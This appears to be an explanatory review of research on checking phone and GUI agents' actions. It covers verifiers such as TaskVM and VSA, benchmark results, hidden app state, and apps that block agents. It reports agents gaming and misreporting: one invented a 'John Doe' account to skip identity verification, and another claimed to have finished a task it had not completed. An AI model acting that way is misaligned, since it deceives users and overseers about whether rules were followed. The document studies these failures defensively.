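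### Visible evidence

TaskVM uses a separate verifier instead of accepting the agent's own report that it has finished. The verifier has to find visible evidence in new screenshots that the agent made the intended change. This requirement is meant to stop an agent from claiming success for something that was already true. If a colleague had moved the briefing to Wednesday before the run, the right date in the calendar would not show that the agent had done anything.

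The logical condition is exact, but the verifier that supplies its facts is a vision-language model, an AI model that reads images as well as text. In the tests, the verifier and the agent both used GPT-5.6-sol. The two did not share their reasoning, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separate calls to one model can still fail in the same way. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the verifier was wrong.

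The check also runs after the change, so if it finds the flight on Saturday, the agent has already moved it. An airline app with VSA's triggers could report the new day before the tap takes effect, and a checker could enforce the preservation condition in time. Every app that holds a protected record would need these triggers, including apps that the task should never touch.

### What the agent can undo

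Because TaskVM may discover a mistake too late to prevent it, it also classifies actions by how far the agent can undo them.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An ordinary action in the app fully restores the old state | Clearing an unsent draft |
| Compensatable | The effect remains, but a further action can counteract it | Sending a correction after a mistaken announcement |
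| Irreversible | The agent cannot restore the old state | Completing a payment |

When the user asks to undo part of a task, TaskVM plans the steps from its record of completed actions. It shows which changes it can and cannot reverse.

The boundaries depend on what counts as undoing. Yang and colleagues classify a mistaken notification as compensatable because the agent can send a cancellation, but they describe a sent message in one of their user-study tasks as irreversible. Both descriptions make sense, since a correction changes what the team believes but does not unsend the first message. Moving the flight back to Friday could also count as compensation, if the airline still has a seat and the user accepts the fee.

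### The benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with a direct agent, which acts from screenshots, and a planning agent, which first writes a plan. All three used the same model on 36 tasks, with three variants of each of 12 types. The researchers scored the runs against the true state of the simulated apps, so an error by TaskVM's verifier could not turn a failed run into a pass.

The ten possible requirements included reaching the right final state, leaving protected records alone and stopping when told to. A strict pass meant meeting every requirement that applied to the task. The predicate mean was the average share of applicable requirements that a system met.

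| System | Strict passes | Predicate mean | Model calls | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 0.870 | 1,126 | 19,960 s |
| Direct agent | 18 of 36 | 0.761 | 1,361 | 9,010 s |
| Planning agent | 17 of 36 | 0.737 | 1,031 | 6,695 s |

TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, or an average of roughly nine minutes per task against four.

TaskVM's three-task lead is weak evidence that it is better than the direct agent. TaskVM passed six tasks that the direct agent failed, and the direct agent passed three that TaskVM failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time (p = 0.51 in a two-sided sign test). Three of TaskVM's six were variants of the same type of task, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

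The larger gap in predicate means is hard to interpret because the averages cover different sets of tests. The researchers could measure only TaskVM on all ten requirements. In a second comparison, where the systems had written procedures to follow, TaskVM led the direct agent by 5.7 percentage points on a related measure. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound was −8.6 points, so that result is also compatible with TaskVM being worse.

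The benchmark provides even less evidence about side effects, because only three runs in the comparison reached the required final state but failed another requirement, such as leaving protected records alone. TaskVM passed 21 of the 22 runs in which it reached that state, the direct agent passed 18 of 20, and the planning agent passed all 17. Tasks with more opportunities for accidental damage would better test preservation conditions.

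The systems differed more clearly in recovery. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six runs that tested this, the direct agent in none of three, and the planning agent in none of five. But only TaskVM had a restore command, so the result mostly shows the value of having one. No system passed any of the three tasks with irreversible actions.

### How people used it

Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people, mostly students and researchers, to supervise an agent through TaskVM and through a chat window. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded runs, including the agent's mistakes, so the agent's ability could not affect the comparison.

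Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used TaskVM's undo function a total of 17 times, while two people asked for an undo through chat a total of four times. Most of the TaskVM undo requests came in tasks that did not call for an undo, which suggests that people undo more when they can see the option.

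Participants intervened no more successfully with TaskVM than with chat. With each interface, 18 of 35 scored interventions had achieved the right result by the end of the task. When asked what the agent had changed, participants were on average 70 per cent confident with TaskVM and 71 per cent confident with chat. They got every question in a set right 57 per cent of the time with TaskVM and 45 per cent of the time with chat. Only eight people answered such questions under both conditions, too few to establish that TaskVM improved understanding. The study therefore found a reliable increase in trust with TaskVM, but no reliable increase in how well people noticed or corrected the agent's mistakes.

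## How well did logical checking do in tests?

Lee and colleagues tested VSA in two ways. They first had it judge recorded runs, half of which matched the user's request. They then connected it to a working agent and counted how many difficult tasks the agent finished. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the rules and powered both the agent and the rival checkers.

### The 300 cases

Each test case pairs a request with a recorded sequence of actions. Lee and colleagues took 125 requests from LlamaTouch, a public test set for phone agents, and added 25 harder ones, the Challenge set. The requests cover 18 widely used apps. LlamaTouch tasks average 5.67 steps and Challenge tasks 19.16.

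The tests used 150 requests paired with runs that carry them out correctly. Another 150 cases pair the same runs with altered requests, which the runs do not carry out correctly. The researchers had no access to the apps' source code, so they marked up the screens by hand to supply the reports that developers' triggers would normally provide.

One Challenge request asks the agent to find Florence's cathedral in Google Maps, pick a nearby attraction with at least 4 stars and 2,000 reviews, and show the wheelchair-accessible walking route to it. VSA's language can easily express the rating and review count, but the destination is harder because the agent has not yet picked an attraction when the model writes the rules. Unless the app declares a variable that compares the route's destination with the chosen attraction, VSA would accept an accessible route to the wrong place. Lee and colleagues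 do not show the specification they used.

The table gives the number of correct verdicts for VSA without stored predicates (cold) and with them (warm).

| Variant | LlamaTouch (250 cases) | Challenge (50 cases) | All 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSA cold | 239 (95.6%) | 44 (88%) | 283 (94.3%) |
| VSA warm | 248 (99.2%) | 47 (94%) | 295 (98.3%) |

The totals come from the preprint, and the split between the two sets follows from the F1 scores in the conference slides by Lee and colleagues. The counts match those scores except for the warm variant on LlamaTouch, where they give 99.2 and the slides give 99.0.

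The preprint's best-known error rates, 2.7 per cent for false alarms and 0.7 per cent for misses, come from the warm variant, which had four false alarms and one miss. The cold variant's scores imply 10 or 11 false alarms and 6 or 7 misses, or rates of about 7 and 4 per cent. On the Challenge set, the cold variant flagged 5 of the 25 correct runs. The cold figures are the better guide to how VSA would perform in an app it has not handled before.

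Lee and colleagues appear to count one verdict per request, however many actions the run contains. A wrong run could therefore count as detected even if VSA flagged a harmless step and missed the mistake. They also do not say whether a warning counted as a flag or whether VSA had to block an action. Because an agent can override warnings, a run that VSA "detected" might still have ended in a wrong booking.

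The accuracy test also included no mistakes made by agents themselves, which are more varied than mismatches created by altering a request. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared three checkers on agents' runs in AndroidWorld, and their accuracy ranged from 78.4 to 90.5 per cent. The best gave a definite verdict on 82 per cent of the runs and was right about 95.1 per cent of those. The tasks and methods differ from VSA's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that agents' real runs are harder to judge.

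### How many alarms would be real

Half the cases in VSA's test were wrong, which is probably a much larger share than a good agent would produce on everyday tasks. The share matters because it determines how often an alarm is justified. If *q* is the share of runs that are wrong, *a* the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, then

P(wrong | flagged) = q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a]

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 50 of them are wrong. At the warm variant's rates, VSA flags nearly all 50 but also about 25 of the 950 correct runs, so only about two in three flagged runs are actually wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of wrong runs, using 7 and 4 per cent as the cold variant's error rates.

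| Share of runs that are wrong | Real alarms, VSA warm | Real alarms, VSA cold |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 97% | 93% |
| 20% | 90% | 77% |
| 5% | 66% | 42% |
| 1% | 27% | 12% |

These percentages are rough because they are based on only four false alarms in 150 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate is about 0.7 to 6.7 per cent. If 5 per cent of runs were wrong, the share of alarms that were real could be anywhere from 44 to 88 per cent.

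As agents improve, a larger share of alarms are false, because there are fewer real mistakes to find. This may not matter much when an alarm only prompts the agent to reconsider. It would matter more if the phone interrupted the user each time, since people who keep seeing false alarms tend to dismiss real ones too.

### The reflection baselines

Lee and colleagues compared VSA with reflection before each action and reflection after it. In the preprint's abstract, they claim to improve accuracy by 20.4 to 25.6 per cent over existing methods. Both figures fit a single baseline accuracy of about 78.3 per cent, since 94.3 / 78.3 ≈ 1.204 and 98.33 / 78.3 ≈ 1.256. That baseline is almost certainly pre-action reflection. Post-action reflection must have scored well above 78 per cent overall, because Lee and colleagues describe it as comparable to VSA on LlamaTouch, which supplies five-sixths of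 the cases.

The conference slides put both baselines much further behind. They appear to give these F1 scores:

| Checker | LlamaTouch | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection before the action | 73.7 | 46.2 |
| Reflection after the action | 84.7 | 59.6 |
| VSA cold | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| VSA warm | 99.0 | 94.1 |

Post-action reflection is now 11 points behind VSA's cold variant on LlamaTouch, so the two are hard to call comparable. The result for pre-action reflection on the Challenge set also changed. In the preprint, it caught a high share of the wrong runs but also flagged 60 per cent of the correct ones. If the false-alarm rate was still 60 per cent, the new F1 score of 46.2 means it caught only 12 of the 25 wrong runs.

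VSA's scores are nearly the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the baselines. Lee and colleagues do not explain in the slides why the baselines did worse. The slides also raise the headline improvement in accuracy to 38.2 per cent.

For a payment, the relevant comparison is with pre-action reflection, and VSA has a large lead over it in both versions. But VSA received hand-prepared reports of what each action would change, while the reflection model had to work this out from the screen. Some of VSA's lead may come from this better information rather than from logic. Lee and colleagues did not test the reflection model with the same reports, which would have separated the two effects.

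### Finishing difficult tasks

In the second test, an agent called M3A attempted the 25 Challenge tasks on a Google Pixel 8. It completed 10 without any checker. Lee and colleagues then reran the tasks with each checker to see whether it helped with the 15 failures.

| Checker | Failed tasks corrected | Total completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 of 25 |
| Reflection before the action | 0 of 15 | 10 of 25 |
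| Reflection after the action | 0 of 15 | 10 of 25 |
| VSA cold | 9 of 15 | 19 of 25 |
| VSA warm | 13 of 15 | 23 of 25 |

The often-quoted gains of 90 and 130 per cent are relative to the original 10 successes. In absolute terms, completion rose from 40 per cent to 76 and 92 per cent.

This is a large effect for such a small test, and luck probably explains little of VSA's result. GPT-4o can behave differently each time, so some failed tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. But the two reflection methods also gave the agent further attempts, and neither produced any new successes.

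The table may not reflect tasks that a checker made worse. The slides show the same 10 original successes under every condition, and Lee and colleagues do not make clear whether they would have subtracted a task that failed only on the second run. They saw no case of a false alarm ending a task that the agent could have finished. This is somewhat surprising for the cold variant, which flagged a fifth of the correct Challenge runs in the accuracy test. The agent may have overridden warnings, or VSA may have translated the requests differently the second time.

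The warm variant's two remaining failures came from unusual app designs. In one, a clock app required the hours, minutes and seconds as a single string of digits. VSA could report that the time was wrong, but its feedback did not explain how to enter the right one.

### Checking or guidance?

Part of the gain in completion may come from VSA's roadmap, which could help a forgetful agent even if VSA never flagged an action. Lee and colleagues argue that the roadmap prevents errors before the checker would need to catch them.

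The difference between the two VSA variants also suggests that good instructions help. Stored predicates lead to better rules, which improve both the checks and the roadmap. Either improvement may have contributed to the four additional tasks completed with the warm variant.

A fairer test would include an agent that receives only the roadmap and another that receives only warnings and blocks, but Lee and colleagues tested neither. They also do not report how many wrong critical actions VSA blocked during these runs, the most direct measure of its value as a safeguard. The completion figures are good evidence that VSA helps an agent finish long tasks, but they show much less about how much harm it prevents.

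A newer agent might gain less from the roadmap because it keeps better track of its own progress. Newer models should also write better rules, so VSA's accuracy could rise even as its effect on completion falls. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication that would settle this. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (2026), a later study of how phone agents can reuse recorded actions, discusses VSA as an example of action verification.

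### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* gives a reason to measure safety and task completion together. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, for a total of 2,970 runs.

*The Verifier Tax* divides runs that reach the right final state into safe successes, which break no rules, and unsafe successes, which break at least one. For example, a run is an unsafe success if the agent changes an order correctly but skips the required check of the customer's identity beforehand. The ordinary success rate counts both kinds, so it can be fairly high even when every success is unsafe.

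The table compares agents without a verifier to agents with a verifier that judged their actions against the company's rules. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

| Model and tasks | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, with checker | Safe success, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
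| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The checker barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and most of their successes were still unsafe, even though the researchers calculate that it intercepted 94.1 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in the retail tasks. Runs with the checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

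Many violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. The final state was correct, but the agent had never verified the customer's identity.

The researchers mainly blame the agents' inability to find a permitted alternative after a block. Judging by their figures, the checker also appears to have missed many violations. The policy checker intervened only 157 times in GPT-OSS-20B's 345 retail runs, so it never intervened in more than half of them. Yet almost all the successful runs broke a rule. The 94.1 per cent figure therefore probably leaves out many of the invented identifiers.

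*The Verifier Tax* proposes catching these with an ordinary program that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain from an earlier tool result. VSA has no equivalent because its language cannot require that a value came from a particular earlier screen.

The study's results may not carry over to VSA. The study used a small language model as its checker, and after three consecutive rejections it let the agent's last proposal through, although this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of the checked runs. VSA never lets a critical action that breaks a rule through, even after repeated rejections. Dantas and colleagues note that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from this one study and needs independent replication.

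More recent work suggests that the effect of checking on task success varies. *CORA* (2026) describes a guard that rates the risk of a phone agent's actions in advance and holds back those rated too risky. On harmless navigation tasks, the agent succeeded more often with the guard than without it.

How much checking helps depends largely on what the agent does after it learns of a mistake. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line and check their own results. When an agent correctly detected an error, it repaired it 49 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 24 to 76 per cent. Agents with higher repair rates also had higher task completion rates (correlation 0.98).

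## What cannot be checked when an app hides its state?

A checker can catch a mistake only if the mistake changes something the checker can observe. Hidden state is any fact about an app that is relevant to the user's request but that the checker cannot observe. Neither better logic nor a better model would let the checker catch a mistake that changes only hidden state.

### Two states that look the same

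Suppose a user asks an agent to order coffee beans and have them sent to the office. The shop's app has two saved addresses, home and office, and its payment screen doesn't show which one the order will use.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Payment screen | Beans, 18 euros, "Pay" | Beans, 18 euros, "Pay" |
| Address selected for the order | Office | Home |
| Right verdict on a tap on "Pay" | Pass | Block |

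A checker that sees only this screen has the same input in both states, so it either passes the tap and misses the mistake in state B, or blocks the tap and raises a false alarm in state A.

The same holds for any predicate. Let v(s) be the checker's view of the app in state s, and let p(s) be the truth value of the predicate that matters. If two states exist with

v(s₁) = v(s₂) and p(s₁) ≠ p(s₂)

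then no checker that decides from v alone can be right in both. Random guessing doesn't help. Suppose the checker passes the tap with probability a, blocks it with probability b and answers "unknown" with probability u. These probabilities are the same in both states, because the input is the same. The miss rate in state B is a, the false-alarm rate in state A is b, and a + b + u = 1, so

miss rate in B + false-alarm rate in A = 1 − u

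If the checker always gives a definite verdict, its two error rates add up to 100 per cent, so it can lower one only by raising the other. It can lower their sum by answering "unknown" more often.

A model could still guess well. If the office is selected in 95 of every 100 such orders, a checker that always approves the tap is right 95 times. But it also approves the five wrong orders, which are the ones it is meant to catch.

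The view v includes whatever the checker has stored. If it recorded the agent selecting the office two screens earlier, and nothing since could have changed the selection, the checker can tell the two cases apart. The agent can also open the delivery details before it pays. Some facts stay hidden whatever the agent opens, such as a rule on the shop's server that replaces sold-out beans with another brand.

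VSA's error depends on whether the shop's developer declared an address variable. If the developer declared one but no trigger reports it, the value stays "undefined" and VSA blocks the payment in both states, which is a false alarm in state A. If the developer never declared the variable, VSA allows the payment in both states, which is a miss in state B.

### Marking up closed apps by hand

Lee and colleagues did not have the source code of VSA's test apps, so they had to mark up the screens by hand. For each screen, they recorded the predicates it affected and the state changes that resulted from actions on it. They consider this equivalent to building VSA into the app.

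That is reasonable for facts on the screen, but a trigger runs inside the app and can read the selected address from memory even when no screen displays it. An annotator can record only what they can see or work out. If the run was recorded, they can also look at the next screen to see what a tap did, but a checker on a live phone can't do this before the tap.

Checks also have to be written for each app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents AnyAppBench, a benchmark that sets agents the same kinds of task in different apps that serve the same purpose. Its 100 task templates and 52 apps make 520 workable combinations. Each combination needed a check suited to the app, because apps store and display the same fact in different ways. The researchers also fixed the version of each app, since an update could stop a check from working.

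VSA's accuracy of 94 to 98 per cent is therefore evidence that the method works when people have prepared a view of each app's state for it in advance. If an app's developer doesn't cooperate and nobody has annotated its screens, VSA has no reported values to compare with its rules.

### What each channel shows

A checker outside the app has four main channels of evidence, and each can omit the delivery address.

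| Channel | What it shows | What it omits | The delivery address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What a person would see at that moment | Content on other pages, below the visible part or behind a window | Absent if the payment screen leaves it out |
| Accessibility tree | The text, type, position and state of on-screen elements | Unlabelled icons, and much of what an app draws as a picture | Usually absent for the same reason |
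| System traces | Events such as opening an app, using a file or contacting a server | What the events mean, and the content of encrypted messages | The trace may show that the app sent an order, but not where to |
| App database | Facts that the app has saved on the phone | Unsaved choices, and facts held only on a server | It may list both addresses without showing which one this order will use |

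Combining channels helps when one fills a gap in another. *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that test the touchscreen software in Volvo's vehicles using both screenshots and the view hierarchy, a structured description much like the accessibility tree. An icon may be visible but have no text in the hierarchy, and the hierarchy may list elements that are off the screen or behind something else.

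The screenshot and the hierarchy can also contradict each other, for example about whether a media player is playing. Volvo's own agent has instructions to trust the hierarchy's markers for "checked", "selected" and "enabled" over the screenshot, and to use a tool to investigate when the two disagree. A disagreement shows the checker that at least one channel is wrong, but the checker gets no such signal when both omit the address. Even an accurate view can go out of date if the screen changes after the checker reads it and before the tap registers.

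The agent's own software can also hide an app's elements. Coati displays its progress in a small window on top of the app. Android marks everything beneath a touchable window as invisible, so in one case Ying and colleagues found only 2 of the 63 elements in the tree. When they let touches pass through the window while reading the tree, 62 appeared.

App databases could be used to check many outcomes that the screen doesn't show. Tran and colleagues sort the evidence for their 100 task templates into durable state, such as a database entry or a saved file, and on-screen state. The evidence is durable for 56 templates, on-screen for 28, and mixed for 16. All ten text-message tasks use durable evidence. The on-screen group includes questions, such as which tasks are due next week, and temporary conditions, such as a running stopwatch.

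The right channel for checking the same request can depend on the app. Two of the clock apps in AnyAppBench save their alarms and timers where a checker can read them, while the others only show them on the screen. A checker that looked for an alarm in a database would work in those two apps and find nothing in the rest.

Tran and colleagues could read saved state because they ran the apps in an emulator, a simulated phone that gives researchers deep access. Ying and colleagues point out that an agent installed as an ordinary app cannot read other apps' private databases. Android lets apps read some saved data, such as contacts, with the user's permission. The checker cannot reach much of the rest, even though it is stored on the phone and would be the best evidence.

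### Evidence that is missing, stale or about the wrong target

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents, using bug reports, repeated test runs and searches for the same fault in other agents. They traced 88 of the failures, or 26 per cent, to screen evidence that did not exist, was out of date or was not tied to the element the agent would act on.

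Hidden state in the strict sense explains only a small part of the 88. Shao and colleagues divide them into three patterns, and their averages imply the following counts.

| Pattern | Approximate failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relies on evidence that does not exist | 35 | A phone agent tries to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements |
| The agent links the right target to the wrong place | 39 | An agent confuses icons on the taskbar with those that open a browser |
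| The agent's tools leave out part of the live state | 14 | A web agent never learns that a table continues to the right |

In most cases in the first two groups, the evidence was available but the software failed to check it, so better engineering could prevent those failures. The third group is closest to hidden state, but even there a different tool would often have revealed the missing fact. One desktop agent typed a WhatsApp message correctly and then clicked "Send", but its own transparent status window lay over the button and received the click. The screenshot showed the button but not which window would receive the click.

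These figures don't measure how common such failures are in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately looked for faults and counted each fault once for every agent that shared it. Only 7 of the 40 agents operate phones. In 119 of the 335 failures, the agent did the wrong thing without a crash or error, which makes these failures easy to overlook.

### Hiding on purpose

Developers hide some state to keep it from other software. In Android 16, a developer can mark any part of a screen as `accessibilityDataSensitive`. Apps that use Android's accessibility services then can't read or operate that part unless they are declared accessibility tools, such as screen readers. Google recommends the protection for login pages, payment flows and anything that displays personal or financial data, which are also the screens where a wrong tap can do the most damage.

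If a developer protects a whole payment page, an agent that depends on accessibility services cannot tap "Pay", so there is no payment to check. Protecting only part of the page is riskier. Suppose a shop's developer marks the delivery address as sensitive but leaves the "Pay" button open. The agent can then place the order without being able to read where it will go, although the user can see the address on the screen. A screenshot might still include the address, unless the developer has also used `FLAG_SECURE`, an older Android setting that keeps a window out of screenshots.

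The security case for these settings is strong. Google reports that criminals use accessibility services to read passwords and financial details from the screen and to tap on the victim's behalf. The Anatsa banking trojan and the Copybara malware both do this, according to heise online's *Android*. The financial app Revolut already had its own defence against such attacks before Google offered one. A helpful agent also needs to read the screen and tap on it, so a rule that stops the malware tends to stop the agent too. An agent's developer could falsely declare it an accessibility tool, but Google says its app store will reject such apps and Android's malware scanner will block them.

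Google tested a broader restriction in a trial version of Android 17 in March 2026. It is part of Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting that gives up some convenience for stronger security. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) reports that the mode removes accessibility access from every app that Google does not class as an accessibility tool, including assistants and automation tools. Android Authority tried the trial version with an app that displays pop-ups and could not grant the app access without turning the mode off. Users may therefore have to choose between the strongest protection and an installed phone agent.

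Apple's iOS isolates apps from each other, so an ordinary app cannot read another app's accessibility tree or tap its buttons. This protects a banking app from a malicious app on the same phone, but it also means an independent developer cannot simply install a checker like Coati, which watches other apps on Android.

### Apps that refuse agents

A phone maker can avoid the accessibility restrictions by building an agent into the operating system. ZTE did this in December 2025 with the Nubia M153, which came with ByteDance's Doubao assistant. The assistant had the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which manufacturers usually reserve for their own system software. This let it read the screen and simulate touches in any app.

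Some apps stopped working with ByteDance's mobile agent almost at once. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) report in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that users said WeChat logged them out when the agent tried to operate it. Two large banks' apps displayed warnings telling users to turn the agent off. WeChat denied taking deliberate action and suggested that its ordinary security controls had reacted. Sacks (2026) writes in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not tell the agent's taps from the user's, which made fraud harder to detect.

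Doubao later published rules that let developers refuse automated operation. By mid-October 2026, 151 apps had refused it, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* gives the count as 155, based on a list that Doubao keeps updating. Tencent and its affiliates account for 66 of the 155, and Alibaba's group for 23.

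Security is only part of the explanation. Shopping platforms earn money from search rankings and advertising, which would have less influence if an agent chose the products. ByteDance also competes with many of these companies. Banks' stated concerns about safety and liability are more credible. Doubao itself has begun to restrict its assistant in banking, payment and lending apps (최, 2026, *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*). It is unclear whether the bank, the user, the AI company or the phone maker would be responsible for a mistaken transfer.

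When an app blocks the agent completely, the agent cannot do anything wrong inside it, but the block can still hide information needed to check a task in another app. If the user says "pay Anna what she asked for on WeChat" and the agent cannot open WeChat, a checker has no requested amount to compare with the payment.

Doubao's rules also let a developer restrict the assistant partially, by forbidding it to read sensitive pages, simulate typing or perform particular operations, such as deletion. Forbidding only the reading could recreate the problem of the hidden address, because the agent would still be allowed to act on information it isn't allowed to see. A developer who hides a page for security would do better to forbid the actions that depend on it too.

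### "Unknown" as a verdict

A checker that cannot see the address can say so. This requires a third truth value. A list of conditions joined by "and" is then false if any condition is known to be false, true if all of them are known to be true, and unknown otherwise. For the coffee order, the conditions might be:

| Item is coffee beans | Address is the office | All conditions together | Sensible response |
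|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Pass the tap |
| True | False | False | Block it and explain the mistake |
| True | Unknown | **Unknown** | Find out the address before paying |
| False | Unknown | False | Block it, whatever the address is |

A separate verdict would let the phone respond differently to a known mistake and to missing evidence, which VSA treats alike.

This "unknown" differs from the "inconclusive" verdict in runtime verification, which may be resolved as the agent continues. The address is already fixed when the payment screen opens, so someone or something has to check it because waiting will not reveal it.

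On steps that Coati's main model plans, a second model compares the screens before and after the action with the expected result and chooses one of five outcomes, including "unknown".

| Outcome | Meaning | What Coati does next |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The expected change appeared | Continues |
| Failed | The action had no effect, or the expected state is absent | Makes a new plan |
| Drifted | The app is in a state that does not fit the task | Recovers or stops |
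| Unexpected | The screen changed in a way the agent did not predict | Reasons from the new screen |
| Unknown | There is too little evidence to decide | Looks again, without assuming success |

Coati also audits the agent's claim to have finished. If Coati cannot carry out the audit, it reports the task as "unverified" instead of complete. Ying and colleagues added this rule after two of 116 audits in an earlier trial timed out and Coati reported those tasks as done.

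Ying and colleagues found a real case of two states that look the same when they asked Coati to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a car-sales app. In one run, it hid only one of six, and the other five were out of sight further down the list. The audit checked only the final screen and accepted Coati's claim to have finished. In a run of another repetitive task, Coati changed all six items correctly, but the audit rejected the result three times because no single screen could show them all. Ying and colleagues conclude that, without further evidence, an honest auditor must either accept results it has not seen or reject correct ones.

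Coati now solves this problem by recording which items it has handled and whether it reached the end of the list, and passing that record to the audit. With the record, it completed the "Sold" task in all five test runs. When more evidence is available, looking for it is better than stopping at "unknown".

For the coffee order, Coati's check before a tap on "Pay" should find that the address is missing from the screenshot. Coati then passes the step to its stronger model along with the name of the missing value, and that model can open the delivery details. But Ying and colleagues write that a failed check never blocks the action, which seems to mean that the tap goes ahead if the check itself breaks down. That default avoids delays, but it lets the agent pay without confirming the address, and a mistake at that point may be impossible to undo.

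When looking is impossible, the remaining option is to ask the user. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let q be the probability that the hidden value is wrong, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of blocking a correct action and k the cost of interrupting the user. Passing the tap costs qM on average and blocking it costs (1 − q)F, so asking is the cheapest choice if

k < qM and k < (1 − q)F

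Suppose the address is wrong in 5 per cent of orders, a misdirected parcel costs the user 20 euros, and blocking a correct order causes 3 euros' worth of trouble. Passing every order then costs an average of 1 euro per order, and blocking every order costs 2.85 euros. Asking is best if the user would rather answer a question than lose 1 euro. It is clearly worth asking about a bank transfer of 2,000 euros, but usually not about a playlist.

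The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly. If the phone only displays the payment screen and asks "Is this right?", the user gets the same incomplete view that wasn't enough for the checker. The question has to name the missing fact, as in "Will this go to your office? The payment page doesn't show the address." The user can then open the delivery details, even on pages that Android or the app's developer has blocked the agent from accessing.

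## Where can app state come from if developers do not supply it?

VSA depends on developers to declare their apps' states and to write the triggers that report them. Lee and colleagues chose this design because developers know how their own apps work, and argue that automatic methods, such as analysing an app's code or having a language model explore the app, cannot define states as precisely.

Writing the code is a small job, at 5 to 10 lines per state, but developers also have to decide which details to declare, test the triggers, and update them whenever a redesign changes a form. They would do this for an agent that another company probably sells. In return they might get fewer mistaken orders, refunds and complaints, which matters more to an airline than to a music app. Companies that already refuse phone agents have no reason to write triggers for them. Agents can also use an app without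 any work from its developer. InfoQ (2026) reports that when an app offers Gemini no direct functions, Google's fallback is to operate the app's screens.

VSA does not test whether a trigger's report is true. If a hotel app reported a room's price without the cleaning fee, by mistake or on purpose, the rule `price ≤ 100` could pass a booking that costs 130. A checker could compare the report with the receipt, but only after the booking. App stores could test triggers before they accept an app, though this would add work for them too.

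### State that app frameworks already hold

Many developers build apps with React Native, Jetpack Compose or Apple's SwiftUI. In these frameworks, the developer stores changing values in declared variables, and the framework redraws the screen when a value changes. The time selected in a booking form is therefore often already stored in such a variable. Lee and colleagues suggest "piggybacking" on this state to reduce developers' work, but they did not implement the idea.

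This could make false reports less likely, because the checker would read the same variables that the app uses to draw its screen. But the variables may not have a clear meaning outside the app. The framework might hold `selectedSlot = 3` where VSA needs `time = 18:30`, and build tools often shorten variable names in the released version. Someone would still have to separate the relevant variables from those that record open menus or scroll positions, and connect them to predicates.

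Timing is also a problem, because the framework detects a change when the app's code makes it, and a tap on "Reserve" may send the booking before any variable changes. This matters less for the restaurant request, because the form holds the restaurant, date and time before that tap. A checker could read them and test R₁, the rule for booking. But it could not tell from the variables that a button marked "Continue" places an order.

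### Predicates inferred from screens

A language model could define an app's predicates, read their values during a task, or do both. Lee and colleagues propose using one to write the definitions, and warn that inaccurate definitions could make VSA unreliable. A person could review the definitions once, before anyone uses them, but could not review every value the model reads while the agent is working.

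Reading values this way puts a fallible reader beneath the logic, as in TaskVM, whose verifier takes its facts from screenshots.

Even simple controls can be hard for agents to read. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao et al., 2025) tested agents on switches and checkboxes. Half the instructions required a tap, and half asked for a setting that was already in place. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took exactly the right action less than 40 per cent of the time. Much of the error came from poor aim. When a tap was needed, they almost always chose to tap but hit the right control only about 20 per cent of the time. More worrying for a checker, every agent tended to tap even when the setting was already correct. Prompting some of the agents to consider the current state did not solve the problem, but training them to do so improved accuracy by more than 30 per cent.

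Wu and colleagues' labelling gives a more direct measure of how accurately models read a control's state. Two models independently judged whether a highlighted control was on or off, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. Of 200 they checked by hand, 91 per cent were right. If a rule needed three such readings, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 75 per cent of the time. The two models date from 2024 and newer ones should do better, but the result shows that two models can agree on a reading and both be wrong.

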